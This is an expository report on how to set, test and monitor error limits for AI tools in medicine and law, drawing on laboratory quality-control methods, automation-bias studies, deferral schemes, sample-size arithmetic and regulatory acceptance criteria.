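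Asking several models the same question helps less than one might expect, because they make many of the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), researchers gave 15 models multiple-choice questions. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote can't show which model is right. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap most among accurate models and among those from the same developer or built on the same design. A law firm that has one AI check another should therefore measure how many errors the second one catches instead of multiplying their error rates.

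### Rare large errors on particular cases

Some errors, which laboratories call interferences, depend on something unusual in the individual case. Many hormone tests use antibodies to capture the hormone, and some patients' blood contains antibodies that bind to the test's ingredients. These patients' results may be badly wrong even though the analyser is accurate for everyone else. The review *Errors within the total laboratory testing process* cites one estimate that interferences of this general kind can alter up to 4% of results from antibody-based tests, and another that is below 2%.

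Jan Krouwer, a specialist in evaluating laboratory tests, argues that the usual total error model, which combines average bias with normally distributed scatter, misses these errors. If a hormone test has no bias and a CV of 5%, an error of 50% is ten standard deviations from the mean. The model implies that such an error will practically never happen, but an interfering antibody can cause one. Krouwer also objects that limits often cover only 95% of results, so the other 5% can be wrong by any amount. He proposes a specification that covers every result.

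The international standard for glucose meters partly meets this objection by requiring 99% of readings to fall in the two safest zones of an error grid. But for someone who tests four times a day, the remaining 1% is about 15 readings a year.

According to Westgard QC's *CLSI EP21 Reaffirms Total Analytical Error as the primary-principle for performance*, EP46, a guideline from a US standards body, warns that the formula may not reflect rare gross outliers, interferences, drift or differences between batches. Another guideline, EP21, avoids assuming that errors are normally distributed by using percentiles of the errors a laboratory observes. This is an improvement, but a laboratory cannot observe an interference unless one of its test samples contains it.

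Routine quality control also misses errors specific to one patient's sample. Laboratories check an analyser by running control samples, which can reveal a bad batch of reagent but not an unusual antibody in one patient's blood that interferes with the test. Rerunning the patient's sample on the same analyser gives the same wrong result. A different test method may reveal the error because the antibody may not affect that method.

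An AI tool can fail in much the same way. Suppose a lease defines "month" as four weeks in a clause on page 60. A tool that summarises leases calculates the renewal deadline from calendar months and gets it wrong on every run, because the clause is still there. The firm's test set may contain no such lease, so the tool's measured error rate could be low. A separate limit on severe errors will not help unless the firm also searches for the unusual documents that cause them.

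### What the reader lets through

When a professional reviews each answer, the final error rate depends on two habits of that person as well as on the AI. If every error the reader rejects is put right,

final error = e × a + (1 − e) × o

where e is the AI's error rate, a is the share of its errors that the reader accepts, and o is the share of its correct answers that the reader wrongly overrides.

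Suppose a hospital allows at most 2% of final decisions to be wrong, and its doctors override 0.5% of the AI's correct answers. If the doctors accept 40% of the AI's errors, the AI may err in 3.8% of cases. In 10,000 cases, it then makes 380 errors, of which the doctors accept 152. They also override 48 of its 9,620 correct answers, for a total of 200 wrong decisions, or 2%. If the doctors accept 80% of the AI's errors, the AI may err in only 1.9% of cases.

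This table gives the highest AI error rate that meets the 2% limit for different readers:

| Share of AI errors the reader accepts | Overrides 0.1% of correct answers | Overrides 0.5% | Overrides 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.5% | 7.7% | 5.3% |
| 40% | 4.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

An AI that acted alone would need an error rate of 2%. At that rate, a reader who accepts 80% of the AI's errors and overrides 0.5% of its correct answers does slightly more harm than good, correcting 40 errors in 10,000 cases and introducing 49. Review also becomes less useful as the AI improves. If the AI errs in 0.5% of cases, even the reader who accepts only 40% of its errors will correct 30 in 10,000 cases and introduce about 50. A human check therefore doesn't always make an AI safer, although a hospital may want one for other reasons, such as accountability.

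The formula counts every error that doctors reject as corrected, but a doctor may replace the AI's wrong diagnosis with another wrong one. If doctors correct only 80% of the errors they reject, the AI's allowance in the 40% example falls from 3.8% to 2.9%.

Errors in the data also reduce the AI's allowable error rate, because the reader often sees the same wrong laboratory result as the AI. If those errors cause 0.4% wrong decisions that nobody catches, 1.6% of the 2% limit is left for the AI and the reader. The AI's allowable error rate is then 2.8% with the more careful doctors and 1.4% with the less careful ones.

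The share of errors that a reader accepts also depends on which errors the AI makes. A pharmacist is more likely to notice a dose 100 times too high than one that is double the correct amount. And if the AI fails mainly on cases that people also find hard, the reader will catch fewer of its errors than a test on ordinary cases suggests. Suppose a radiologist and an AI each miss 20% of cancers. If their misses were independent, only 4% of cancers would be missed by both, but if the same cancers are hard for both, that share could be as high as 20%. *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics* (2026) tested this on mammograms and found that predictions assuming no correlation between the AI's and radiologists' scores did not match the measured performance.

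### How often people accept wrong advice

Researchers can measure acceptance by giving professionals advice that the researchers know is wrong. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing* (Tajima, 2026) summarises an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 physicians and nurses judged whether moisture had damaged the skin around wounds. Correct advice from the AI raised the odds of a correct decision about tenfold, which would turn a 50% chance into a 91% chance. Wrong advice significantly reduced accuracy. Longer work experience nearly doubled the odds of a correct decision.

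The experiment is good evidence of automation bias, but its odds ratios do not give the acceptance rate that the formula needs. Some people who gave the wrong answer after wrong advice would have given it anyway. If 20% of nurses misjudge a wound without help and 50% do so after wrong advice, then 50% accepted the error, but the advice caused only 30 of those 50 percentage points.

The rate probably has to come from local tests, since it depends on the staff, the task and how the tool presents its advice. Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, make the general case for measuring how an AI affects its users before an organisation deploys it.

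Tajima's own study is a simulation that asks how accurate an AI must be to keep nurses' errors below a chosen level. In its main version,

final error = reliance × (1 − AI accuracy)

Reliance is the share of the AI's recommendations that the nurse follows. This is the earlier formula, assuming no wrong overrides and that the nurse follows wrong advice as often as right advice. Reliance rises with the AI's accuracy and task difficulty, and falls with the nurse's experience. Tajima simulated 10,000 decisions for each of 27 combinations of accuracy, experience and difficulty.

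| AI accuracy | Ten years' experience, simple task | No experience, complex task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 21% | 41% |
| 70% | 14% | 26% |
| 90% | 5% | 9% |

When the AI was 90% accurate, the predicted error rate was below 10% for every kind of nurse and task. This follows from the model's assumption that nurses add no errors of their own, which means the final error rate cannot exceed the AI's, however much they rely on it. The comparison between users and tasks is more informative. To keep errors below 20%, the AI needs to be 78% accurate when novices use it for complex tasks, but only 54% accurate when experienced nurses use it for simple ones.

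The data on reliance came from 3,502 online workers, not nurses, who used an AI in three experiments to predict whether people at speed-dating events would want to meet again. In one experiment, they agreed with the AI 64% of the time when its accuracy was 50% and 66% of the time when it was 80%, so they barely adjusted to its quality. Tajima chose the effects of experience and difficulty from theory instead of estimating them, and describes the resulting thresholds as illustrative. Varying those assumptions changed the threshold for novices on complex tasks only modestly in most cases, but it could not test whether nurses treat an AI's clinical advice the way online workers treat dating predictions.

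Tajima also tried a version in which nurses can make their own mistakes when they override the AI. Experienced nurses on simple tasks still relied on their own judgement instead of the AI in about 43% of cases, even when the AI was perfect. If their judgement was right 80% of the time, the final error rate never fell below 8.6%, however accurate the AI was. In another variant, nurses caught half of the wrong recommendations they would otherwise have followed, and the AI accuracy needed to keep novices' errors below 20% on complex tasks fell from 78% to 52%. Training people to spot bad advice could therefore help as much as a large improvement in the AI, if such training works.

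### When the AI checks the clinician

The clinician can also decide first, and the AI can then look for mistakes. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, built a tool called AI Consult that works this way. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied its use in 39,849 visits to 15 clinics.

AI Consult sends the electronic record to a language model, GPT-4o, as the clinician fills it in. A green tick means the model flagged no concerns, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can choose to open. A red warning appears when the model flags a serious problem. The clinician must acknowledge the warning before continuing but may still ignore it. Penda randomly assigned about half the clinicians in each clinic to see these responses. For the rest, the tool ran in the background and recorded what it would have shown.

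The researchers then gave 5,666 visit records to 108 independent physicians, who did not know about the tool. During the main study period, clinicians with AI Consult made 32% fewer errors in taking histories, 10% fewer in ordering tests, 16% fewer in diagnosis and 13% fewer in treatment. Diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%, based on calculations from the published figures. These are large improvements, but the remaining error rates are far above any limit of a few per cent.

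The AI missed some of the remaining errors. The physicians still found a treatment error in 34% of visits that ended with a green tick for treatment, compared with 68% of those that ended in red. Correcting the rest depended on clinicians acting on the warnings. If a tool flags 40% of diagnostic errors and clinicians correct 40% of those, only 16% of all diagnostic errors are corrected.

At first, many clinicians did not act on the tool's red warnings. Both groups finished 35% to 40% of visits with a red warning unresolved, although the clinicians without the tool couldn't see it. Penda then made the tool faster, appointed respected colleagues to coach others, and told clinicians how often they left red warnings unresolved compared with their peers. The share fell to 20% in the AI group and remained around 40% in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% in the first month, too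 small to distinguish from chance, and 13% in the main period that followed.

Clinicians also changed what they did before any warning appeared. The share of visits in which the tool's first response was red fell from 45% to 35% in the AI group and stayed at 45% to 50% in the other group, so clinicians seem to have learned from the tool to avoid common mistakes. But the tenth of clinicians who left the most red warnings unresolved slipped back towards the end of the study, which an average would not show. A hospital that sets an error limit for a team should therefore check the least engaged members separately.

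The study has some weaknesses as evidence about patients. The physicians graded written records, so a clinician who wrote fuller notes could have appeared to give better care without doing so. The physicians also agreed only modestly on what counted as an error, at 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers found no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study, selected the physicians and took part in the analysis.

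### Sending uncertain cases to a person

A hospital can also let the AI decide only the cases it handles reliably and leave the rest to people. *Defining operational safety in clinical artificial intelligence systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for separating these two groups, the Safety-Aware Receiver Operating Characteristic (SA-ROC). It applies to any tool that gives each case a risk score.

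The hospital first sets a target for the share of the AI's positive decisions that must be correct, and another for its negative decisions. The method then uses past cases to find the lowest score above which positive decisions meet their target, and the highest score below which negative decisions meet theirs. The AI acts alone on cases that score outside these two cut-offs, and a person reviews the cases in the grey zone between them.

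Kim and colleagues tried this on 1,000 mammography cases with two FDA-cleared AI products. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy case. It was 0.93 for the first product and 0.88 for the second. But when the researchers allowed no missed cancers among the women an AI cleared, the first could clear only 167 women and the second 290. The first did better at more lenient targets. A hospital that wanted to clear healthy women automatically with the highest certainty might therefore buy the second product, despite its lower overall score.

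The zero-miss result may not hold for other patients. The researchers' method picked a cut-off that left no cancers among the cleared women in these 1,000 cases, but the next 1,000 may include a cancer that scores below it. Even if the researchers had fixed the cut-off beforehand, 290 correct clearances in a row would still be compatible with missing a cancer in about 1% of cleared women. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the strictest cut-offs rest on few cases and may be unstable, and that the method needs testing at several hospitals and on new patients.

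The targets also depend on how common the disease is. In the standard group of the Swedish MASAI trial, about 7 in every 1,000 women had cancer. An AI that cleared everyone in that group would be right more than 99% of the time, so it would meet a target of 99% correct negative decisions without detecting any cancer. So a hospital would also need to limit the share of cancers that the AI misses.

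Deferral also changes the reader's part of the error. Kim and colleagues found that radiologists also struggled with cases in the grey zone. Suppose an AI decides 60% of cases with an error rate of 0.5%, and doctors decide the other 40%. At the doctors' usual error rate of 2%, the total would be 1.1%. But the deferred cases are the hard ones, and if the doctors get 4.25% of them wrong, the total is 2%, which is the hospital's whole allowance.

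Radiologists often raised false alarms about the women whom the AI could clear with the highest certainty. Letting the AI clear these women alone would avoid those false alarms and the work of reading the scans. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the radiologists, because the researchers defined this group so that it contained no cancers for them to find.

When a person still sees the AI's verdict, a label such as "safe" could encourage automation bias. Kim and colleagues suggest asking clinicians to record a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's output, hiding the output until they ask for it, or adding a short delay. They did not test whether any of these reduces the share of errors that people accept.

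The study covered only yes-or-no classifiers and left language models to future work. One way to defer a language model's uncertain cases would be to run each case several times and send it to a person if the answers differ. Under this rule, a reviewer would see the glucose meter document that produced three different conclusions in five runs, but not the lease with the four-week month, because the tool gives the same wrong deadline every time.

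## Checking that a system meets its limit and continues to

A hospital that has set an error limit must test a tool against it before using the tool, then keep testing as the software and the patients change. The size of the first test depends mainly on how strict the limit is.

### How many cases a test needs

Suppose a tool makes no errors in 100 test cases. It may still make errors in use, since a tool that is wrong 2% of the time has a 13% chance of getting 100 cases in a row right. But the result does make high error rates unlikely. If the true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%, and it is approximately

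upper bound ≈ 3 / n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. To show that an error rate is below 1%, a hospital therefore needs 300 cases without an error. To show that it is below 0.1%, it needs 3,000. Any errors in the test raise these numbers:

| Errors found | Cases needed to show a rate below 1% | Cases needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
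| 1 | 474 | 4,740 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 775 | 7,750 |

A small test that allows no errors will reject many good tools. A tool with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the 1% limit, has a 26% chance of making at least one error in 300 cases and failing. If the hospital plans for 474 cases and allows one error, the chance of failure drops to 8%. The hospital has to choose the plan in advance, because if it starts with 300 cases and adds another 174 only when it finds one error, a tool with an error rate of exactly 1% will pass 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

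The formula also assumes that the cases are independent and typical of the tool's future work. Ten questions about each of 30 patients give the hospital less evidence than one question about each of 300 patients, because one misleading record could cause ten errors.

### Rare errors and small groups

Limits on severe errors are usually the strictest, so they need the largest tests. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, a hospital would need 30,000 cases without a severe error. If an expert took ten minutes to check each case, that would be 5,000 hours of work, or roughly three years for one person.

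Even a looser limit can be hard to verify. The law firm in the earlier example, which compared two tools for summarising leases, allowed 5 severe errors per 1,000 leases. Tool A made 2 in 1,000, but the upper bound on its error rate is 6.3 per 1,000, so the firm hasn't shown that the tool meets the limit. To show that, it would need to test about 1,260 leases and find no more than 2 severe errors.

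Software could save time by picking out suspicious cases for experts to check, but many of its alerts may be false. *From Algorithm Performance to Laboratory Deployment* (Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad, 2026) describes a study of software that looks for blood samples with the wrong patient's name on them. Because such mix-ups are rare, between 1% and 67% of its alerts would be correct, depending on the threshold. The software also can't show how many errors remain among the cases it did not flag, so experts still need to check a random sample of those.

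Small groups of patients cause a similar problem. Only people with a disease count towards a tool's sensitivity, so if 2% of patients have it, a hospital needs about 15,000 patients to find 300 who do. Dividing those 300 by age or sex leaves few in each group. In *Multi-Site Real-World Performance of Commercial AI for Pulmonary and Incidental Pulmonary Embolism*, Mansuri, Chavoshi and colleagues (2026) tested an AI that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs, on 30,678 scans. Only 18 of the scans with clots came from outpatients under 40. The AI detected clots in 17 of those 18 (94%), but the exact 95% confidence interval is 73% to nearly 100%, so even a study this large can't show whether the AI works unusually well or badly for this group.

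### How laboratories check their tests

Laboratories can learn more from each sample because they measure how large an error is as well as whether it breaks a limit. Suppose 20 readings of one sample have a standard deviation of 1%. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the laboratory can predict that about 1 reading in 370 will be more than 3% from the average, even if none of the 20 was that far out.

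US laboratories must validate a new test before they use it. The ADLM (formerly AACC) position statement *Advancing laboratory medicine through consistent data and responsible oversight* explains that they check the test's accuracy, precision and reference intervals, and the range of values it can report.

Once the test is in use, staff run control samples with known values, usually every day. Gruber, Hausch and Mueller (2024), in *Internal Quality Controls in the Medical Laboratory*, describe the routine. The laboratory buys enough control material to last a year or more, if possible, and collects at least 20 readings on different days to establish the mean and standard deviation. It generally uses two concentrations, ideally with one near a value at which doctors make a decision. Staff plot each new result on a Levey–Jennings chart, which has lines at one, two and three standard deviations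 from the mean. They then apply control rules, often called Westgard rules after James Westgard. Common ones reject a run if:

- one result is more than three standard deviations from the mean;
- two results in a row are more than two standard deviations away on the same side;
- four results in a row are more than one standard deviation away on the same side.

One extreme control result often points to random error, while several on the same side of the mean suggest bias. Stricter rules catch smaller faults but cause more false alarms. If a laboratory ran controls at two concentrations and stopped whenever either result was more than two standard deviations from its mean, it would stop a properly working test 8.9% of the time. With 20 tests, that averages nearly two false alarms in every round of controls.

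When a result breaks a rule, staff first measure a fresh vial of control material, in case the old one has deteriorated. If the fault persists, they stop reporting patients' results and fix the cause. They then retest patients' samples in batches of ten, working backwards until they reach a batch that needs no corrections. A hospital could do the same after an AI fault, but only if it had stored the tool's inputs and outputs.

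Controls can make up as much as 35% of all measurements, although laboratories reject fewer than 1% of runs. Gruber and colleagues report that many laboratories follow these methods only partly or not at all, perhaps because of the cost and complexity.

Proficiency testing adds an outside check. For most regulated tests in the United States, a programme sends each laboratory five samples three times a year. Staff must test them as they would patients' samples, and may not discuss the results with another laboratory before the reporting deadline. To pass, a laboratory usually needs at least four of the five results within the limit. A laboratory that fails two rounds in a row, or two out of three, may have to stop offering the test.

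Fifteen samples a year are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if all 15 are within the limit, the upper bound on the share of results outside it is about 18%. A laboratory with 10% of its results outside the limit would still have a 92% chance of passing a given round. Proficiency testing therefore mainly finds serious failures, and laboratories rely on their daily controls to find smaller ones.

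### The sigma metric

The sigma metric shows how much room a test has before its errors exceed the allowable total error (TEa):

sigma = (TEa − |bias|) / CV

A test's sigma is the number of standard deviations between its average result and the nearer edge of the allowable range. Suppose a calcium test has a total allowable error (TEa) of 2.3%, a bias of 0.5% and a coefficient of variation (CV) of 0.6%. Its sigma is (2.3 − 0.5) / 0.6, or 3. If its errors follow a normal distribution, about 1 result in 740 will be outside the limit.

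A sigma of 3 leaves little room for drift. If the bias rises to 1.1%, sigma falls to 2 and about 1 result in 44 is outside the limit. Staff could easily miss the change, because only about 1 control result in 44 would be more than three standard deviations from the old mean. The laboratory therefore needs to run controls often and check them against several rules. If the CV were 0.3%, sigma would start at 6 and fall to 4 after the same drift, with only about 1 result in 30,000 outside the limit. Staff would also notice the drift sooner, because about 1 control result in 6 would be more than three standard deviations from the old mean.

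A hospital could calculate sigma for an AI that returns measurements. If it allowed an error of 6 mm in a tumour's diameter, and the tool had a bias of 1 mm and a standard deviation of 2.5 mm, sigma would be 2. But sigma, like the total error model, can miss rare large errors, such as when the tool measures a blood vessel by mistake. For an AI that returns categories, a hospital has to count errors, so it still needs large samples.

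### What carries over to AI

Validation before use is the easiest check to carry over to AI. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics, advises hospitals to test AI on their own patients and scans even if it has the CE mark required for sale in Europe. A hospital can also run a tool in silent mode, where it processes current cases but clinicians don't see the output. The platform described in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (2026) requires this stage before a model's results reach clinicians. A silent test can reveal the AI's errors, but not how many of them a clinician reading the scans would accept.

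Daily controls are harder to copy because AI has no equally useful control material. A laboratory tests the same control sample each day to detect changes in the analyser's results as the machine ages and staff change reagents. With AI, the patients and scanners may change while the software does not. If a hospital reruns the same 300 X-rays every month, unchanged software will generally give the same answers, even if a new scanner has made it unreliable for current patients. A fixed set of cases can detect changes in the software, but the hospital also needs recent cases with new reference answers. Laboratories have a milder form of this problem because control material doesn't always behave like patients' blood, so some also track the moving average of patients' results.

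Test cases can also leak into an AI's training data if someone publishes them or sends them to a vendor that trains on its customers' data. If a model is wrong about 5% of new cases but has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test, its measured error rate will be 4%. Proficiency testing offers some protection because the organisers send new samples in each round. A hospital can likewise keep its test cases private and replace them regularly.

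The AI may also influence the reference answers. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad cite research by Day and colleagues on a system already in clinical use. The system had affected how people classified cases, and those classifications then went into its retraining data, which distorted the new version's apparent performance. To avoid this, a hospital can have people classify some cases without seeing the AI's answers.

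A vendor's update can make earlier test results irrelevant. A hospital can retest with less work by running the old and new versions on the same cases and asking experts to judge only the answers that differ. If the versions disagree on 200 of 10,000 cases, those 200 are enough to show which version made fewer errors in the test. They don't show the overall error rate, since both versions may have given the same wrong answer on many of the other 9,800.

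Test results may not apply to new kinds of work, even if the software hasn't changed. A law firm that tested a tool on office leases doesn't know how well the tool will handle the firm's first hotel lease.

The frequency and size of later checks determine how many people a fault affects. Suppose a hospital's tool handles 200 cases a day and an update raises its error rate from 2% to 6%. If the hospital checks once a month, the update could cause about 240 additional errors before the next check. A small check might also miss the problem. If staff examine 50 cases and investigate only if they find at least four errors, they have only about a 35% chance of detecting the change.

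### Monitoring AI in use

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a study that found only 9% of AI healthcare tools registered with the FDA had a plan for monitoring after deployment. One obstacle is a shortage of reference answers, because few hospitals can pay experts to judge cases a second time. Organisations also keep their data in separate systems, which *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) identifies as another obstacle.

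Radiology has gone furthest with these checks, partly because a radiologist usually writes a report on every scan. In 2026 the American College of Radiology approved a standard for using imaging AI. According to the College's announcement, *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026), practices should test each tool locally, monitor it for drift and define "stop rules". The announcement gives no numerical limits for those rules.

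The American College of Radiology also runs a registry called Assess-AI, which covers 12 uses of AI, such as finding bleeding in the brain. A language model extracts the radiologist's findings from the report, and the registry compares them with the AI's result. The college gives participating sites their rates of agreement alongside national figures. Its *Assess AI Report User Guide* says the facility reports are updated monthly.

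Radiologists can agree with an AI more often while care gets worse. Suppose the AI is wrong about 5% of scans and radiologists never override its correct answers. If they accept 40% of its errors, the registry will show 97% agreement, and 2% of scans will be misread. If they become less careful and accept 80% of its errors, agreement will rise to 99%, but 4% of scans will be misread. To detect this, a practice needs some readings by radiologists who haven't seen the AI's output.

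Mansuri and colleagues also used radiologists' reports to test commercial AI, across a health system with 17 facilities. On scans that doctors had ordered to look for pulmonary embolism, one tool's sensitivity was 86.8%, compared with 94.9% in the manufacturer's evidence to the FDA. A companion tool for detecting unexpected clots on other scans had a sensitivity of 73.5%, compared with 89.7%. Specificity was higher than in the manufacturer's evidence for both tools. A stricter cut-off for raising an alert would produce this pattern, so the software had not necessarily deteriorated. The researchers also couldn't confirm that the hospitals were using the version the FDA had cleared.

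The averages combined very different detection rates for different kinds of clot. The main tool found 99.3% of clots at the point where the main lung artery divides, but only 72.9% of those in the smallest branches and 65.3% of those that were not recent. Even these figures may be too favourable, because the study counted the AI as correct when both it and the radiologist missed a clot, and excluded about a quarter of the scans for poor image quality or an uncertain report.

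Other monitoring checks for technical failures. Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *State of the AI*, describe how the Mayo Clinic tracks 17 of its own radiology algorithms, which together run more than 10,000 times a week. Staff noticed from weekly counts and control charts that two algorithms had stopped receiving images. In one case, someone had changed the description attached to the scans, so the system no longer sent them to the algorithm. Staff also traced repeated failures of another algorithm to the large, thin-sliced images from new scanners. When that algorithm failed, specialists had to outline arteries by hand, and the median turnaround rose from 19 to 44 minutes. An accuracy test that counted only the cases the AI answered would miss such faults. But technical monitoring mostly cannot reveal a wrong answer that looks normal.

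Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tried to detect changes in AI output without reference answers. They ran old chest X-rays from two NHS trusts through two commercial products. For each finding, they used a cumulative chart to check whether the odds of a positive result had doubled or halved, allowing for the patients' age and sex. At one trust, the charts showed shifts in four findings. Some of these may have been false alarms, because the researchers used many charts and each had about a 5% chance of one. A change in output could also mean that the patients had changed.

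The equivalent data from the other trust were lost because the platform kept them for only 30 days. The share of cases in which readers there agreed with the AI rose from about 70% to 83% during the study, according to the researchers' statistical model. Without reference answers, the researchers couldn't tell whether the readers had learned when to trust the AI or had become less careful. Some of the researchers work for the company behind the platform.

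ADLM wants laboratories and other healthcare organisations to monitor AI in ways that resemble both quality control and proficiency testing. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad describe a study close to proficiency testing, in which five AI models answered questions about 177 images taken from such tests. The best model was right on 78.5% of the images overall and 92% of the urine images, while laboratories usually need 80% to pass. But the study compared the models only once. In a true equivalent, an outside body would regularly send new cases to every hospital using a tool, which could also reveal faults in how one hospital had installed it.

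### A proposal to certify failure rates

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) point out that the EU's AI Act and similar frameworks require evidence of safety without defining acceptable risk in numbers. They propose a two-stage certificate. In the first stage, a public authority sets the acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of input variation the system must handle, ε. For a car's emergency braking system, that range might include glare and scratches on the lens.

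In stage two, the developer tests whether the system's failure rate is below δ. The test doesn't require access to the model's internal workings:

1. Take an input that the system classifies correctly and make many randomly altered copies within the range ε.
2. For each copy, record the highest confidence score that the system gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforming them mathematically if they don't.
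4. Use that distribution to calculate the chance that a wrong answer's score will cross the threshold for failure.
5. Repeat this for many inputs, average the results and add a margin for sampling error. The system passes if the total is no higher than δ.

Separating the stages is sensible. Engineers can't discover δ by testing, because it depends on how much risk society will accept. If the authority publishes δ, other people can dispute it or repeat the test. US laboratory regulation already works in a similar way. CMS sets the limits, and independent programmes test laboratories against them.

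The comparison with aviation is less convincing. Levy and Perl cite the requirement that a critical function such as flight control fail no more than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). To establish that rate, aviation engineers rely partly on backup systems, since sampling would require 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in 10 billion hours. For software, engineers also rely on a strict development process in which they trace each requirement through the code and tests. Neither method transfers easily to AI, because two AI models often make the same mistakes and engineers can't trace a requirement through a neural network in this way.

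The proposed test also can't realistically establish such a low rate. Its margin for sampling error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which works for any distribution of results but requires very large samples. For a limit of 1% and a test with no failures, it requires about 15,000 inputs instead of 300. For Levy and Perl's example of 10⁻⁹ at 99% confidence, it requires about 2 × 10¹⁸, which would take more than 70 years at a billion inputs a second. Levy and Perl say developers can calculate the sample size in advance, but they don't calculate it themselves, and their braking example contains no measured results.

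For professional work, the choice of inputs is a bigger problem. The test starts with inputs that the system already classifies correctly, so it leaves out ordinary mistakes. Suppose an AI misreads 5% of scans and changes its answer on 0.1% of slightly altered copies of the rest. Its certified failure rate could be close to 0.1%, because the test excludes the 5% it misreads. Random alterations also don't reproduce differences between real patients, such as a rare disease.

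The assumption of a normal distribution matters most for rare failures. On small networks where researchers could calculate the exact answer, the method's estimates were less than 1% off. That may be good enough for a limit of 5%, but it doesn't show that the method is accurate at one in a billion. For language models, the scores often aren't normally distributed when the alterations are typing errors. Levy and Perl suggest switching to alterations that give a normal distribution, such as replacing words with similar ones. But the authority was supposed to choose alterations based on what happens in use, and a hospital whose staff make typing errors needs to know how those errors affect the system.

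A regulator could keep stage one and use a simpler test in stage two. If it allowed severe errors in 1% of cases, it could require the tool to complete 300 cases, drawn at random from the work it will do, without a severe error. This test would include ordinary mistakes and require no assumption about confidence scores, but it would be practical only for limits much looser than aviation's.

### The European laboratory federation's checklist

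EFLM, which organised the Milan conference, has published a checklist for AI models that use laboratory data. Carobene, Cadamuro and colleagues, in *EFLM checklist for the assessment of AI/ML studies in laboratory medicine*, add six items to an existing checklist for medical AI. Researchers should report:

- the method, instrument and units for each laboratory test;
- each test's analytical variation and its natural variation within and between people, and how they allowed for these;
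- details that affect a result's meaning, such as whether the patient had fasted;
- how they made results from different methods comparable;
- whether they tested the model on outside data, and how similar those data were to the original data;
- the code and definitions they used to prepare the data.

Details such as the units a laboratory uses can change a model's answer. Laboratories report D-dimer, a marker of blood clotting, in two kinds of unit that differ about twofold. A model trained on one could mistake a normal result in the other for a high one.

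The item on variation draws most directly on laboratory error limits. Researchers can use a test's CV to simulate scatter in a model's inputs, as Andersen and colleagues did for the MELD score. They can also simulate bias. Baniahmad and Bani-Ahmad report that Yesil and colleagues added 26 combinations of plausible bias to the inputs of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model's performance varied, but the differences were not statistically significant.

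The checklist sets no numerical error limit. A study could report that its model misclassified 30% of patients and still satisfy all six items. A single limit would make little sense for models with such different uses, but the federation could ask researchers to state the error rate they consider acceptable for their model's intended use and explain where that figure came from, as anyone proposing a limit for a laboratory test should already do under the Milan consensus.

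## Thresholds now used for medical AI

Regulators and hospitals already allow AI in medical work, mostly without setting error limits by the methods laboratories use. Some of their figures come from earlier products or from committees, and several sets of rules contain no figure. Where there is a figure, the developer has usually proposed it, and a regulator or buyer has decided whether to accept it.

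### US device approval

A developer that wants to sell AI as a medical device in the United States generally tests it against acceptance criteria, the minimum results the device must reach. According to Shrestha's *Definitive Guide to AI/ML SaMD Acceptance Criteria* (2025), the developer sets these criteria, and the FDA may ask for higher ones if it thinks they are too low. Shrestha works for a consultancy that prepares applications to the FDA, and wrote the guide partly because official documents contained no starting numbers.

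The developer then has to justify the figure. According to Shrestha, the strongest support is a special control, a condition that the FDA attaches to a whole type of device. The public summary for the predicate, a similar device already on the market, ranks second, followed by other devices, published clinical results and, last, expert opinion. Most of these sources describe what existing products or doctors achieve, so the resulting limits mainly follow the state-of-the-art model. A developer can therefore justify a criterion without calculating how the device's errors would affect patients.

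Shrestha also used AI to extract criteria and results from the FDA's public summaries for 784 AI devices:

| Measure | Median criterion | Median result |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 80% | 92.5% |
| 95th-percentile distance between outlines | 4.8 mm | 2.3 mm |
| Time to notify a doctor | 210 seconds | 47 seconds |

These figures are approximate. Shrestha checked only a sample by hand, and the summaries contained almost three times as many results as criteria. The figures also cover only devices that reached the market, so they can't show how often a device failed its own test.

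Developers may set the criterion below the result they expect because tests are small. If a tool finds 90 of 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 82% to 95%. If even the lower end had to meet the criterion, the developer could not safely set a criterion much above 80%.

Whether 80% sensitivity is enough depends on how the tool is used. Some software only moves urgent scans up a radiologist's worklist, and the American Medical Association's *AI Tool Evaluation Guide* (2025) notes that a doctor still has to review the images. If such a tool flags 80 of 100 brain haemorrhages, the other 20 patients wait their normal turn. If software with the same sensitivity read the scans alone, those 20 might leave without a diagnosis.

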